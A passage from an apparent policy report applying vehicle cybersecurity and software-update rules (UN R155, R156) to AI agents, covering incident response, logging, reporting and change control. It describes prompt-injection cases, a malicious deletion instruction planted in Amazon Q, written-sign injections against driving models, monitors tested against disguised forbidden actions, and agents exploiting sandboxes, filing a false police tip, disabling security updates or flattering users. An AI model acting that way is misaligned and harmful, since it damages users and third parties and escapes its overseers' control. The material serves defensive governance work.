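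- Each payment has its own number, and the bank refuses a number it has already processed. The agent can then safely repeat a step.
- The agent only prepares the payments. Ordinary software sends all 40 together after the agent has finished, so stopping the agent earlier leaves nothing half done.
- For each tool that changes something, the developer provides a way to reverse the change, such as cancelling a booking.

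An agent cannot take back an email or a tip to the police once it is sent. Holding such messages for ten minutes before they go out gives the monitor time to catch a bad one, with little inconvenience to most users.

Staff should stop an agent in an order that preserves the evidence. They first block further tool calls, then withdraw the agent's keys, then copy its memory and the state of its machine, and only then shut it down. Deleting the machine first may destroy the only copy of the text that hijacked the agent. Staff need to withdraw the keys because a stolen key will still work after the program is closed. Before restarting the agent, they should restore its memory from a copy made before the incident, since a false note saved during the hijacking could redirect the next run.

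### Full logs and privacy

R155 requires monitoring to respect the privacy rights of car owners and drivers, particularly on consent. It also leaves privacy law in force (paragraph 1.2). A car can often meet these requirements by sending the maker technical messages that don't reveal where the driver went.

An agent's log is more intrusive than a vehicle's because investigators need the content that the agent read. For example, they need the text of an email to find out whether it hijacked a personnel manager's assistant. A complete log would also contain every health record that the assistant opened, so a thief could steal those records from the log without hijacking the assistant. Consent only partly solves this problem, because the manager can agree to the logging but the employees in the files and the strangers who write to her have usually not been asked.

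The company could store only a fingerprint of each text and a pointer to the original. This protects privacy well, and the company can use the fingerprint to prove that a particular email was the one the agent read. But if someone has since changed the web page or deleted the email, the company cannot recover the original text from the fingerprint.

Deleting full logs after a short time limits the damage from a theft but can destroy evidence. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only 30 days, it could not have found January's incident in August. That case does not justify keeping everything, because Anthropic's transcripts came from tests, whereas an office assistant's log contains a lot of information about other people. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers and deployers will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless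 other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. The first contains the configuration, times, tools, access rights and fingerprints, and the company keeps it for a year or longer. The second contains the full encrypted text, which software deletes after perhaps 60 days unless an alarm has frozen it. Two people must agree to open this second log, and the system records that they did. The company would still lose text from a slow attack noticed only in the third month, so an organisation with valuable secrets and few outside correspondents might choose a longer period.

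### Ten practices from the US agencies

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes closest to an official procedure for incidents in which agents act without instruction. The table applies the ten practices to the personnel manager's assistant.

| Stage | Practice | For the personnel manager's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | No tool for sending, no outside links, and a way to cut off its access at once |
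| Prepare | 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | A scale of severity, regular drills, and an address where outsiders can report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Alarms for blocked links and for searches that do not fit her question |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Planted test cases, and a log that the assistant cannot reach |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Freezing the full text of the affected runs |
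| Respond | 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | Blocking its tool calls and withdrawing its keys |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Closing the route, repeating the tests and restoring its memory |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Telling the employees whose records leaked |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | Informing the data protection authority |
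| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Publishing what happened without the working attack text |

The advice on technical controls is the most specific, and it directly addresses the message board. Developers should run agents on infrastructure they discard after one use, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and route necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also look for places where an agent could leave something for later, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

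The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that did not become control incidents but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Anthropic's review of recent tests of pre-release models found misconfigured sandboxes that models had used without compromising any outside system. A company can learn from such cases which limit to repair before an agent does harm, if someone records them. R155's annual report covers attacks and the state of protections, and has no separate category for near-misses.

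The voluntary practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, with an emphasis on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The document says the practices may also apply to deployers, but NSA (2026) goes further and strongly encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them. NSA's announcement also describes control incidents as significant actions outside the user's intent, which would include hijackings, whereas the guidance itself excludes actions that result from an injection. A company that deploys agents should ignore this exclusion when it prepares for incidents, because staff will rarely know the cause when the first alarm arrives.

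Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit. The guidance asks developers to create channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents, but victims can use them only if they know whose agent was responsible. The Philadelphia police, for example, had a false tip and no apparent reason to contact Anthropic. It would help if agents identified their operator on every form, though attackers would fake the identification. The FBI's warning already describes attackers who label their software "authorized" or "security-scan".

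### Reporting deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter reporting deadlines than R155. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale by then. Makers must report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and inform affected users.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| R155 | Results of monitoring, including new attacks | At least once a year |
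| Cyber Resilience Act | A weakness in a product that attackers are exploiting | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month of the fuller notice |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as serious harm to health or property | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
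| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice gives 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU data protection law | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours |

The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for them start to apply. A 2022 US law provides for critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule that would put it into effect was still pending in September, and key details were uncertain, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

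Like R155, the Cyber Resilience Act assumes an attacker. Under the Act, a weakness counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A hijacked mail assistant could fit that description, but the false tip does not, because there was no attacker. The false tip also did not cause the kind of harm that the AI Act calls serious, so none of the deadlines in the table would clearly have applied to it, even if it had happened in Europe.

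The European deadlines also generally start when the company becomes aware of the event. OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and Anthropic did not know about January's break-in until August. A company can therefore meet a 24-hour deadline while reporting an incident seven months after it happened, and a company that does not check its logs may never have to report anything.

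### What a rule modelled on R155 would have required

R155 is stricter about detecting attacks than about reporting them. Before approval, the authority must check that the maker has taken measures to detect attacks, respond to them and log data for investigators. An equivalent rule for agents would require monitoring from the first day of sale.

| Duty under a rule copied from R155 | Attack on Hugging Face | False tip to the police |
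|---|---|---|
| Being able to detect events and preserve evidence | Not as a condition of approval, because the agents were under test and not on sale | From the day the product went on sale, if the rule also covered the maker's own use of it |
| Responding | Within a "reasonable timeframe", if the rule counted it as an attack on the product | The same |
| Reporting to the authority | In the next annual report, possibly as late as July 2027 | The same |
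| Telling the victim | No duty | No duty |

OpenAI published its disclosure eight days after the investigated period ended, far sooner than an annual report would have required. R155 asks for more frequent reports "if relevant", so an authority could have demanded one earlier, but only if it had learned of the incident. The two months in the Philadelphia case would also have met the annual deadline. A copy of R155 would instead have helped by giving an authority the power to check the company's report and order repairs. The investigators at OpenAI had only the access and the period that the company gave them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigation. An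 authority could make that compulsory.

A rule for agents would need to cover harm that an agent does to others, including during tests that can reach real systems. It should require the company to tell identifiable victims as soon as it has confirmed the event, since a police force can discard a false tip only if it knows the tip is false. It should also limit how long a company may leave certain records unreviewed. Most of an agent's actions would have to be reviewed automatically, but submissions to police, courts and emergency services are probably rare enough for a person to read each one within a day or two. If Anthropic had done this, it could have withdrawn the tip that same week. Developers might object that the rule would catch too few cases to justify the work, which is probably true of a company whose agents never need to contact such bodies. That company could block its agents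 from those bodies' websites and would then have no submissions to review.

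## Controlling updates and other changes

Carmakers usually fix weaknesses found through monitoring with software updates, but a bad update can also cause harm. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), or R156, requires carmakers to run a software update management system (SUMS), a set of audited processes for preparing, checking, delivering and recording updates. Certification and approval follow the same steps as under R155, except that the certificate's expiry does not affect the approvals.

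R156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. Controlling these packages is enough for a car because its behaviour rarely changes without one, but an agent's behaviour can also change in response to input such as an email.

### One steering update under R156

Suppose drivers complain that a car's power steering gives too little help in severe cold, and engineers write new software for the steering control unit.

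They first look up what the cars contain. The software that matters for steering approval has an identification number called an RxSWIN, in which X stands for the number of the regulation. Steering falls under UN Regulation No. 79, and UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* explains that the maker would start the number with "RX79" and add its own number for the version of the steering software. A register for each RxSWIN lists all the relevant software, with version numbers and a fingerprint of each program. The maker can use the register to check that a car contains the right software.

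The engineers then trace the update's effects. R156 requires the maker to identify other systems that depend on the updated one, such as a lane-keeping function that steers with the same motor. The maker must also record whether the update changes anything an approval relies on, adds a function the approved vehicle lacked, or affects any other system needed for safe driving.

The maker uses this to work out whether it needs to extend the approval. Here, the new software changes the force needed to turn the steering wheel. The steering regulation limits that force, so the old test results no longer cover the car. The maker applies for an extension, the technical service tests the new version, and the software gets a new RxSWIN. If the engineers had only corrected a spelling mistake in a fault message, the register would show a new version and fingerprint, but the RxSWIN could stay the same.

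Before release, the maker verifies the software, lists the target vehicles and checks the update against each car's last known configuration, since a garage may have fitted a different steering unit. The maker must also protect the update against manipulation before and during delivery.

Over-the-air updates must meet further conditions. The car must have enough power to finish the update and, if necessary, to undo it. If installing the update while driving could be dangerous, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during the installation. If the installation fails or stops halfway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk. If somebody has to recalibrate a steering sensor afterwards, the update may proceed only with a skilled person present or in control, which probably means a visit to a workshop.

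Before an update, the driver must be able to find out what it is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the driver must be able to find out whether it worked. R156 does not require the driver's consent. The maker records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval for it, and that the software passed its checks. The authority and the maker must keep the documents supporting the approval for at least ten years after production ends.

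The maker is the first to judge whether an update affects an approval. The authority learns of the maker's decision only if the maker applies for an extension or an auditor reads the records. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on engineers being able to tell what a change will affect.

### The dispute over software numbers

The original R156 let makers choose whether to use an RxSWIN. A second version, the 01 series of amendments, makes it mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that WP.29 adopted this version in November 2025 by 42 votes to none, and that certificates must now state which version they cover because makers may have to change their processes to comply with the new one.

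The vote did not settle how the number should work in practice. Each RxSWIN belongs to a regulation other than R156, such as the one on steering, and those regulations need matching provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add them to the rules on braking, steering, speed limiters, emergency braking and several other systems. In February 2026 OICA, the carmakers' association, doubted that this would add much and saw a risk of circular references between R156 and the other regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). In September it warned that the UN would have to amend more than 100 regulations. France replied that all the working parties had a mandate to do so, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026) records. Later that month GRVA asked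 for an amended version of the plan for its next session.

Negotiators also disagree about whether R155 should have its own number. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the CS/OTA Task Force left this undecided in April 2026. The task force removed R155 from the plan in June, but GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the September minutes still lists the wording on R155 as needing revision. One likely difficulty is that much of the software in a connected car affects its cyber security, so an R155 number might change with almost every update.

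Cars may need updates long after the factory has stopped making them. Under the plan, production would not count as finally ended if the maker intended to seek extensions for such updates. The maker could also get separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones. The Netherlands expressed concern about both ideas.

If a car does not store its RxSWIN, the maker must declare the car's software versions to the authority and repeat the declaration after every change. In early September, Japan proposed that the maker instead declare the link between the versions and the RxSWIN. Japan's draft of 20 November would keep the existing declarations and also require the maker to declare the link. Japan also asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access to the maker's register.

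The UN has not yet agreed on which updates count as minor, so anyone writing change rules for agents has no finished list to copy. The task force's draft terms of reference, which run to November 2029, mention a classification of update categories as one possible product.

### An update that installed correctly and then stopped cars

In October 2025 Stellantis, which makes Jeeps, sent an over-the-air update to Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids in the United States. Ars Technica reported that the update was for the entertainment system's telematics, but some cars lost power while driving, and a few owners said this happened at motorway speed. Stellantis withdrew the update, advised owners who had already installed it to avoid the hybrid and electric modes, and sent out a fix within days.

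R156 does not apply in the United States, and its rule on restoring the previous version would probably not have helped, because it covers only failed or interrupted updates. This update installed successfully and caused trouble later. The duty to trace dependencies was more relevant, because an update to a communications system had interfered with the drive system. Wireless delivery spreads both repairs and mistakes much faster than the 2015 Jeep recall, which relied on USB drives and dealers.

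Staged release limits this kind of harm. Suppose a maker has 100,000 cars to update, and the update has a fault that stops one car in 200 on the first day. Updating every car at once would stop about 500 of them. Updating 1,000 and waiting a day would stop about five, and the maker could cancel the remaining updates. This works only if the fault appears quickly, somebody is watching for it, and the first cars resemble the others. For example, a September trial in Spain would not reveal a fault that occurs only in frost.

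Rollback, returning to an earlier version, helps cars that already have the faulty version. The car must be parked first, since restarting its control units in traffic could be as dangerous as the fault. Rollback also conflicts with a security rule, because R155's list of threats includes attackers who bring back old software with known weaknesses. The car should accept only earlier versions that the maker still considers safe.

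The provider of a hosted agent can stage releases and roll them back more easily than a carmaker can. But Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that two different models run under one name during a staged release, so the log must record more than the name. Rolling back the model also leaves changes to the agent's memory in place.

### What changes an agent

The table lists the parts of an agent's configuration and the data it retrieves, and marks which changes to them would count as updates under R156's definition.

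| Part | Example of a change | Would the rule see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer retrains the model | Yes, at the developer; a customer may get no notice |
| Standing instructions | The builder adds a sentence about tone | Yes, if it comes in a new release; probably not if an administrator edits a settings page |
| Tool code | The supplier changes how a search works | Only if the company installs the new version itself |
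| Tool descriptions | The supplier rewords a description | Usually not, because the agent's software loads it from the supplier's server |
| Permissions | An administrator opens another folder to the agent | Only if the change comes in a release |
| Memory | The agent saves a note about the user | No |
| Retrieved data | A new email arrives | No |

R156 therefore assumes that a product's behaviour changes only when somebody updates its software. The vehicle industry keeps this true even for software that learns. According to one document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems in cars do not train while in use, and retraining produces a new version, which the maker must assess again. Freezing an agent's weights does much less to keep its behaviour constant, because the same model will act differently after reading a new note or email.

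It makes more sense to control what these changes can do than to widen the definition to cover every change, which would not work because a mail assistant would need a fresh assessment for each message it received. The builder could let the software save to memory only preferences the user has stated herself, never text from an email. The limits on tools and outgoing information have to hold whatever the retrieved text contains.

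### Two bad updates to AI products

A company may know about a change and test it, yet still not foresee its effect. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. A week later, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more flattering.

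OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured flattery. A staged release could give little warning here, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

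OpenAI fixed the problem quickly by a carmaker's standards. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

R156 also relies on the assumption that a small change has a small effect that engineers can trace. If a steering motor changes, they can list the systems that use it and test those. Nobody can make such a list for a model's weights, because training towards one goal alters weights that the model also uses for other tasks. After retraining, a company therefore has to repeat its tests across the agent's whole range of work, and the tests will still miss some effects.

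In July 2025, an outside attacker got a malicious instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, an extension for the popular code editor VS Code. The extension contains a coding agent, and programmers had installed it nearly a million times. The instruction told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, an access token with excessive permissions had let the attacker add the change to the source code. An error in the attacker's code kept the instruction from running, and Amazon reported no damage to customers' resources. Amazon withdrew the release and issued a clean one.

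The update came from Amazon, so checking its source would not have protected customers. R156 addresses this by requiring makers to protect updates from manipulation before the update process starts. For Amazon, that would have meant giving the token narrower rights and having a second person review the change. The reviewer would also need to know that a paragraph of English can be as dangerous as a program. A tool that scans code for malicious commands may miss such a paragraph.

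### One configuration and five changes

A company can adapt the RxSWIN to its agents by computing an identifier from the parts of each agent's configuration. A standard program turns each part into a fingerprint. The example below, for the personnel manager's assistant, uses invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

| Part | What the company fingerprints | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
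| Model (M) | The exact version name that the developer gives | 4f2a |
| Standing instructions (I) | The full text | 91c0 |
| Tools (T) | The version and description of each tool | d37b |
| Permissions (P) | The list of tools, mailboxes and folders the assistant may use | 08e5 |
| Output limits (O) | The rule that removes outside links and images | b6f1 |
| Memory rules (R) | Which notes the assistant may save, and from which sources | 2c9d |

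The company joins the six fingerprints in a fixed order and computes a fingerprint of the result. It does the same with the last three alone. If H is the function that computes a fingerprint, this gives two identifiers:

Configuration identifier = H(M, I, T, P, O, R)

Limits identifier = H(P, O, R)

The configuration identifier changes whenever any part of the configuration changes. The limits identifier works more like an RxSWIN, since it changes only when somebody alters the limits that the approval depends on. The company can use the two identifiers to sort most changes automatically. If neither changes, the company only logs the event. If only the configuration identifier changes, the company repeats its tests, and if both change, someone has to approve the agent again.

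| Change | Identifiers that change | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant notes that the manager likes short answers | Neither | Log | The memory rules allow preferences she has stated herself |
| The builder rewrites one sentence of the standing instructions | Configuration | Retest | The model receives the sentence in every run, and nobody can predict its effect from the wording |
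| The developer releases a new model version | Configuration | Retest | The limits still hold, but the new model may be easier to hijack |
| A supplier rewords the description of the file search | Configuration | Retest, once a person has read and accepted the new text | The description guides the model and could contain a hostile instruction |
| The company adds a calendar tool | Both | Approve again | An invitation can carry confidential text to an outside address |

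The company should sort changes by what they make possible. The calendar tool, for example, would give the assistant its first way to send data out of the company, even though a calendar sounds more harmless than a new model.

The scheme needs some exceptions. Removing a permission also changes the limits identifier, but the company can allow that at once because the assistant can then do less. Repeating 3,000 test runs for every reworded sentence would be wasteful, so the builder could test such edits together once a week, then test them separately if the result got worse. If a retest gives results below the agreed minimum, the company should go back to the previous configuration or put the assistant through approval again.

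A fingerprint shows that something has changed, but not how much the change matters. For a hosted model, it can miss changes entirely, because the company has fingerprinted only the model's name, which may stay the same when the developer alters the model. Running a fixed set of questions every night could reveal some unannounced changes. But Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 24 questions about governance and got identical answers, so their test could not have detected one model replacing the other. Questions that a model answers correctly only about half the time would work better, because they would show both improvement and decline. Any fixed set can still miss a change that affects only other questions.

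### Change plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faces a similar problem with devices whose makers retrain their software. It handles this with predetermined change control plans, for which Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022. The maker submits a plan with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application.

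According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, which should be specific and must keep the device within its intended use. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, including the results each new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

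For the personnel manager's assistant, a plan might let the company move to later versions of the same model. It would state the tests, the minimum results, the share of users who get the new version first, and the events that trigger a rollback. Someone would have to decide all this when no launch was pending, which makes it harder to excuse a poor result later. The FDA's requirement to assess changes together is also relevant to the GPT-4o case, where each change had looked good by itself.

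The method suits agents less well than medical software in one respect. Attackers adapt to an agent's defences, unlike the patient scans that medical software examines. A plan for an agent should therefore require testing each version against new attacks, in addition to any fixed tests.

A plan cannot cover unannounced changes by tool suppliers, so it would work best for new model versions and revised standing instructions. New tools and wider permissions would still need separate approval. An authority would also have to reject vague plans, because one that allowed "improvements to the model" would have covered the GPT-4o update even if no one had considered the risk of flattery.

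### Fixing identity to authority instead of weights

Qin and colleagues consider robots that keep learning after delivery. A fingerprint of such a robot's weights is out of date after the first update, and a version name soon refers to something that no longer exists. They propose instead to tie the robot's identity to a signed statement of its authority, and to use a fingerprint of that statement as the robot's identifier. The statement sets out what the robot is for, what it must not do, which powers and abilities it has, what kinds of memory it keeps, which bodies it may control, who may update it and how auditors can check it.

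The robot may learn, form memories and gain skills by itself as long as it stays within the statement, and the software records each step in a signed log. Any change that would widen its authority, such as a new power, a different body or another model supplier, requires the operator's signature and produces a new identifier. The limits identifier in the example above follows the same principle, but Qin and colleagues let the robot's learned parts change without a retest and rely on a monitor outside the model to keep every action within bounds.

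The monitor evaluates an action by its effect, meaning what the action reads, writes, changes or spends. Qin and colleagues tested four monitors against 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action.

| What the monitor checks | Forbidden actions it let through |
|---|---|
| The action's name | 75% |
| Forbidden words in the request | 50% |
| The path to the file, as written | 25% |
| What the action actually touches as it runs | 0% |

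This is good evidence against relying on tool names, which Qin and colleagues describe as a common default. The zero result is weaker evidence, because the true rate could be about 9 percent even if the 32 attempts were a random sample. The developers had also seen one family of these attacks defeat the simpler monitors before they built the last one, so the test does not show how well it would work against a new kind of disguise.

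Qin and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. Their guarantee holds only if the monitor always identifies an action's effect correctly. This is possible for a restricted set of actions, but no method can do it for every program an agent might write. An operator who has to sign too often will start signing without reading. Someone can also draw the boundary in the wrong place at the start. They know of no robot that has completed its working life under such a scheme, and they tested the monitor separately from AEROS, their main example system. They built AEROS themselves and advise readers to weigh the example accordingly, although the article's formal declaration lists no competing interests.

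The two bad updates show where the proposal would fall short for agents. The GPT-4o update gave the model no new powers, so it would have kept the same identifier while its answers got worse. The hostile instruction in Amazon's extension would not have changed the identifier either, because the statement of authority would have stayed the same. The monitor could have blocked the deletions only if the statement prohibited them, and programmers often want a coding agent that can delete files. The operator could instead let the agent delete files only in the current project, where the programmer has a backup, and require a signature for anything in the cloud. That would limit the damage from a hostile update, but the company would still need to retest new models to notice one that had merely become worse.

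## Applying the procedure to vehicles that run on learned models

Many cars now use neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training examples, to detect lane markings and recognise road signs. Some also have a language model that answers the driver's questions. R155 applies to these cars as it does to any other, so they are a good test of how well its procedure works for learned models.

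### Stickers, tape and written signs

In 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, published a study of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The researchers reverse-engineered the software of a Model S, then put three small stickers on the road at a test site. Autopilot detected them as a lane marking and steered the car into the oncoming lane. Hiding a real lane was harder because it required markings that a driver would notice. The lab did not measure how often the attack succeeded. Tesla replied that a driver could override Autopilot at any time by steering or braking, but a driverless car lacks that safeguard.

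In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues tested a simpler target, a research model that processed one frame at a time. When they put black and white stickers on a stop sign, the model misclassified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on cars already on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but overall success was much lower than the earlier research suggested.

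One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to make the system miss it in every frame. If the frames were independent, stickers that work in 84.8 percent of them would work in ten in a row only about 19 percent of the time (0.848¹⁰). Real frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, since one misreading may be enough. In 2020 the security firm McAfee showed that a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera in two older Teslas read it as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate. Mobileye, the camera's maker, objected that the altered sign could have fooled a person too.

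Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together and can read any writing in view. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues placed signs with written commands in the scene and used software to search for the most effective wording and appearance. Up to 81.8 percent of attacks succeeded against DriveLM, a research driving system. Similar signs misled drones and a small robotic car. These signs are prompt injections in the physical world, and the attacker needs no connection to the vehicle. The success rates are a poor guide to cars on sale, which would normally have further checks between such a model and the steering.

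### Where an altered sign belongs in Annex 5

The threat list in UNECE's regulation has no entry for an input that somebody has crafted to fool a model. Four entries come close.

| Entry in Annex 5 | Prescribed measure | Fit with an altered road sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, such as false satellite positions | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | Poor: a road marking carries no signature |
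| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Poor: the camera works normally and nobody connects to the car |
| Manipulation of what a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near the gearbox | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The description fits, but the attacker needs no access to the car |
| Tampering to evade monitoring systems | Access control, possibly with a comparison of data from different sources | The threat is different, but the comparison would help |

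A car that reads 85 on a sign can compare the number with its map and obey the lower limit. This check would have prevented the attack with tape, but it would not stop a false 20 mph sign from making the car brake hard on a motorway. The map may also be out of date at roadworks, where the signs matter most.

A maker must consider altered signs even though the annex omits them, because its duties extend to unlisted risks. The risk is not hard to rate, since copying the sticker attack takes hardly any time, skill or equipment, which makes feasibility high, and a head-on collision is a severe harm. Enforcement is weaker for unlisted threats. The regulation expressly requires the authority to refuse approval if the maker overlooked a listed threat, but the maker's analysts or the assessors have to think of an unlisted one themselves. Adding altered signs to the annex would largely solve this.

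### Language models on the dashboard

BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz all offer voice assistants that run on large language models. Stappen and colleagues explain that such assistants can already operate the climate control, windows and lights, use outside services and learn the driver's preferences. The assistants can also be unreliable even when no one is attacking them. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, leading models consistently succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks that required them to clear up an ambiguous request.

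An assistant may soon also deal with other companies' agents, for example to book a restaurant. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a common format for this. Like R155's signature check, the protocol authenticates the sender but does not check whether the content is safe, which it leaves to the receiving agent. An attacker who has compromised a restaurant's agent could therefore send injected text over a properly secured connection.

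Stappen and colleagues illustrate each of their seven kinds of asset with a hypothetical attack rather than a reported one.

| Asset | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | The assistant bombards the driver with questions on a motorway |
| Mental and emotional well-being | An outside agent sends a false warning of engine failure |
| Privacy | A planted note in memory makes the assistant send out the car's position |
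| Knowledge and belief | Corrupted data leads it to recommend unsafe routes |
| Money and other resources | It runs the air conditioning at full power until the battery is empty |
| Reputation and dignity | It announces a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues |
| Relationships and trust | It asks the driver's family for money in the driver's name |

The motorway example would be a nuisance in an office, but in a car it could kill someone. Research cited by Stappen and colleagues found that a driver's attention can take up to 27 seconds to recover after using a voice system. At 100 km/h, the car covers 750 metres in that time. Asking the user to confirm an action is therefore a worse safeguard in a car than at a desk, because the question distracts the driver, who has little attention to spare for answering it.

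### Do the standards assume predictable parts?

*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) considers language models that also help decide how a car drives. In its design, a personal agent works out what the user wants, and a driving strategy agent proposes routes and manoeuvres. Neither controls the car directly. Ordinary software with fixed rules checks each proposal against the shape of the road, traffic law, the risk of collision and limits on acceleration.

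This division is sound, and it resembles the advice to put an office agent's limits in ordinary software. But the check cannot catch every manipulation. In one attack chain, an attacker plants false preferences in the personal agent's memory, the strategy agent plans around them, and the plan passes the check because it is physically safe. The software would prevent a crash, for example, but not a detour to a place where thieves were waiting.

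Eslami and Yu rate 15 threats from OWASP's list in six settings, from a manually driven car with a simple assistant to an autonomous one with highly capable agents. Each threat gets separate scores of 1 to 4 for its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it persists and how far it distorts the agent's goals, and the four scores are added. Memory poisoning gets the minimum total of 4 in the simplest setting and moves towards the high and critical bands as the agents gain influence over driving. The scores are judgements, and adding them can mislead, because a threat that scores 4 for safety and 1 for everything else would total 7, which counts as low.

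R155 never mentions determinism. It requires processes for finding, treating, testing and monitoring risks, and a maker could apply them to a component that responds differently every time. Eslami and Yu write that ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN's security rules assume deterministic components with well-defined behaviour, but this is wrong as a description of R155's text.

People make the assumption when they carry out those duties, for example when they test one car on behalf of the whole type. Stappen and colleagues make a narrower and more convincing claim, that the TARA method was developed for deterministic systems with well-defined interfaces. The method's points table supports this claim because it ignores the chance that an attempted attack fails. Regulators could fix much of this by lengthening the threat list and adding guidance on repeated testing, without changing the core of R155.

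### Hazards without a fault

Vehicle engineers already knew that a component can work as designed and still cause harm. ISO 26262, the older safety standard, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error, but a camera can mistake a white lorry for a bright sky without either fault. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers such hazards, along with foreseeable misuse. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, counts it among the main references for connected and autonomous vehicles.

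Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual trailer. They improve the design or restrict where the function may operate, then test widely to find conditions they missed. This method suits an agent's uninstructed actions better than TARA does, because it doesn't require an attacker. For the agent that disabled security updates to keep a server running, an engineer would ask which goals and obstacles tend to produce such behaviour, then vary them in tests.

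However, ISO 21448 excludes security attacks. It covers a road sign that has faded in the sun but not one that somebody has painted over, which falls under ISO/SAE 21434, although the camera may receive the same image from both. If separate teams work on safety and security, each may leave the sign to the other. R155 barely connects safety and security. A footnote gives the earlier version of ISO 21448 as an example of what an authority's assessors should know, but the regulation does not require makers to follow the standard.

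ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It gives makers guidance on setting safety requirements for a learned component, checking that the training data cover the conditions it will encounter, testing it, and monitoring it after release. The maker then uses this evidence to argue that the component is safe enough.

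This partly answers the question of what could count as evidence for a component that nobody can understand by reading it. It works best for a company that trained the component itself. A carmaker that trains its own camera network can examine the images it used, but one that connects its dashboard to a hosted language model cannot examine that model's training data, so it is in the same position as any other company that deploys an agent.

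### The UN's rules for automated driving

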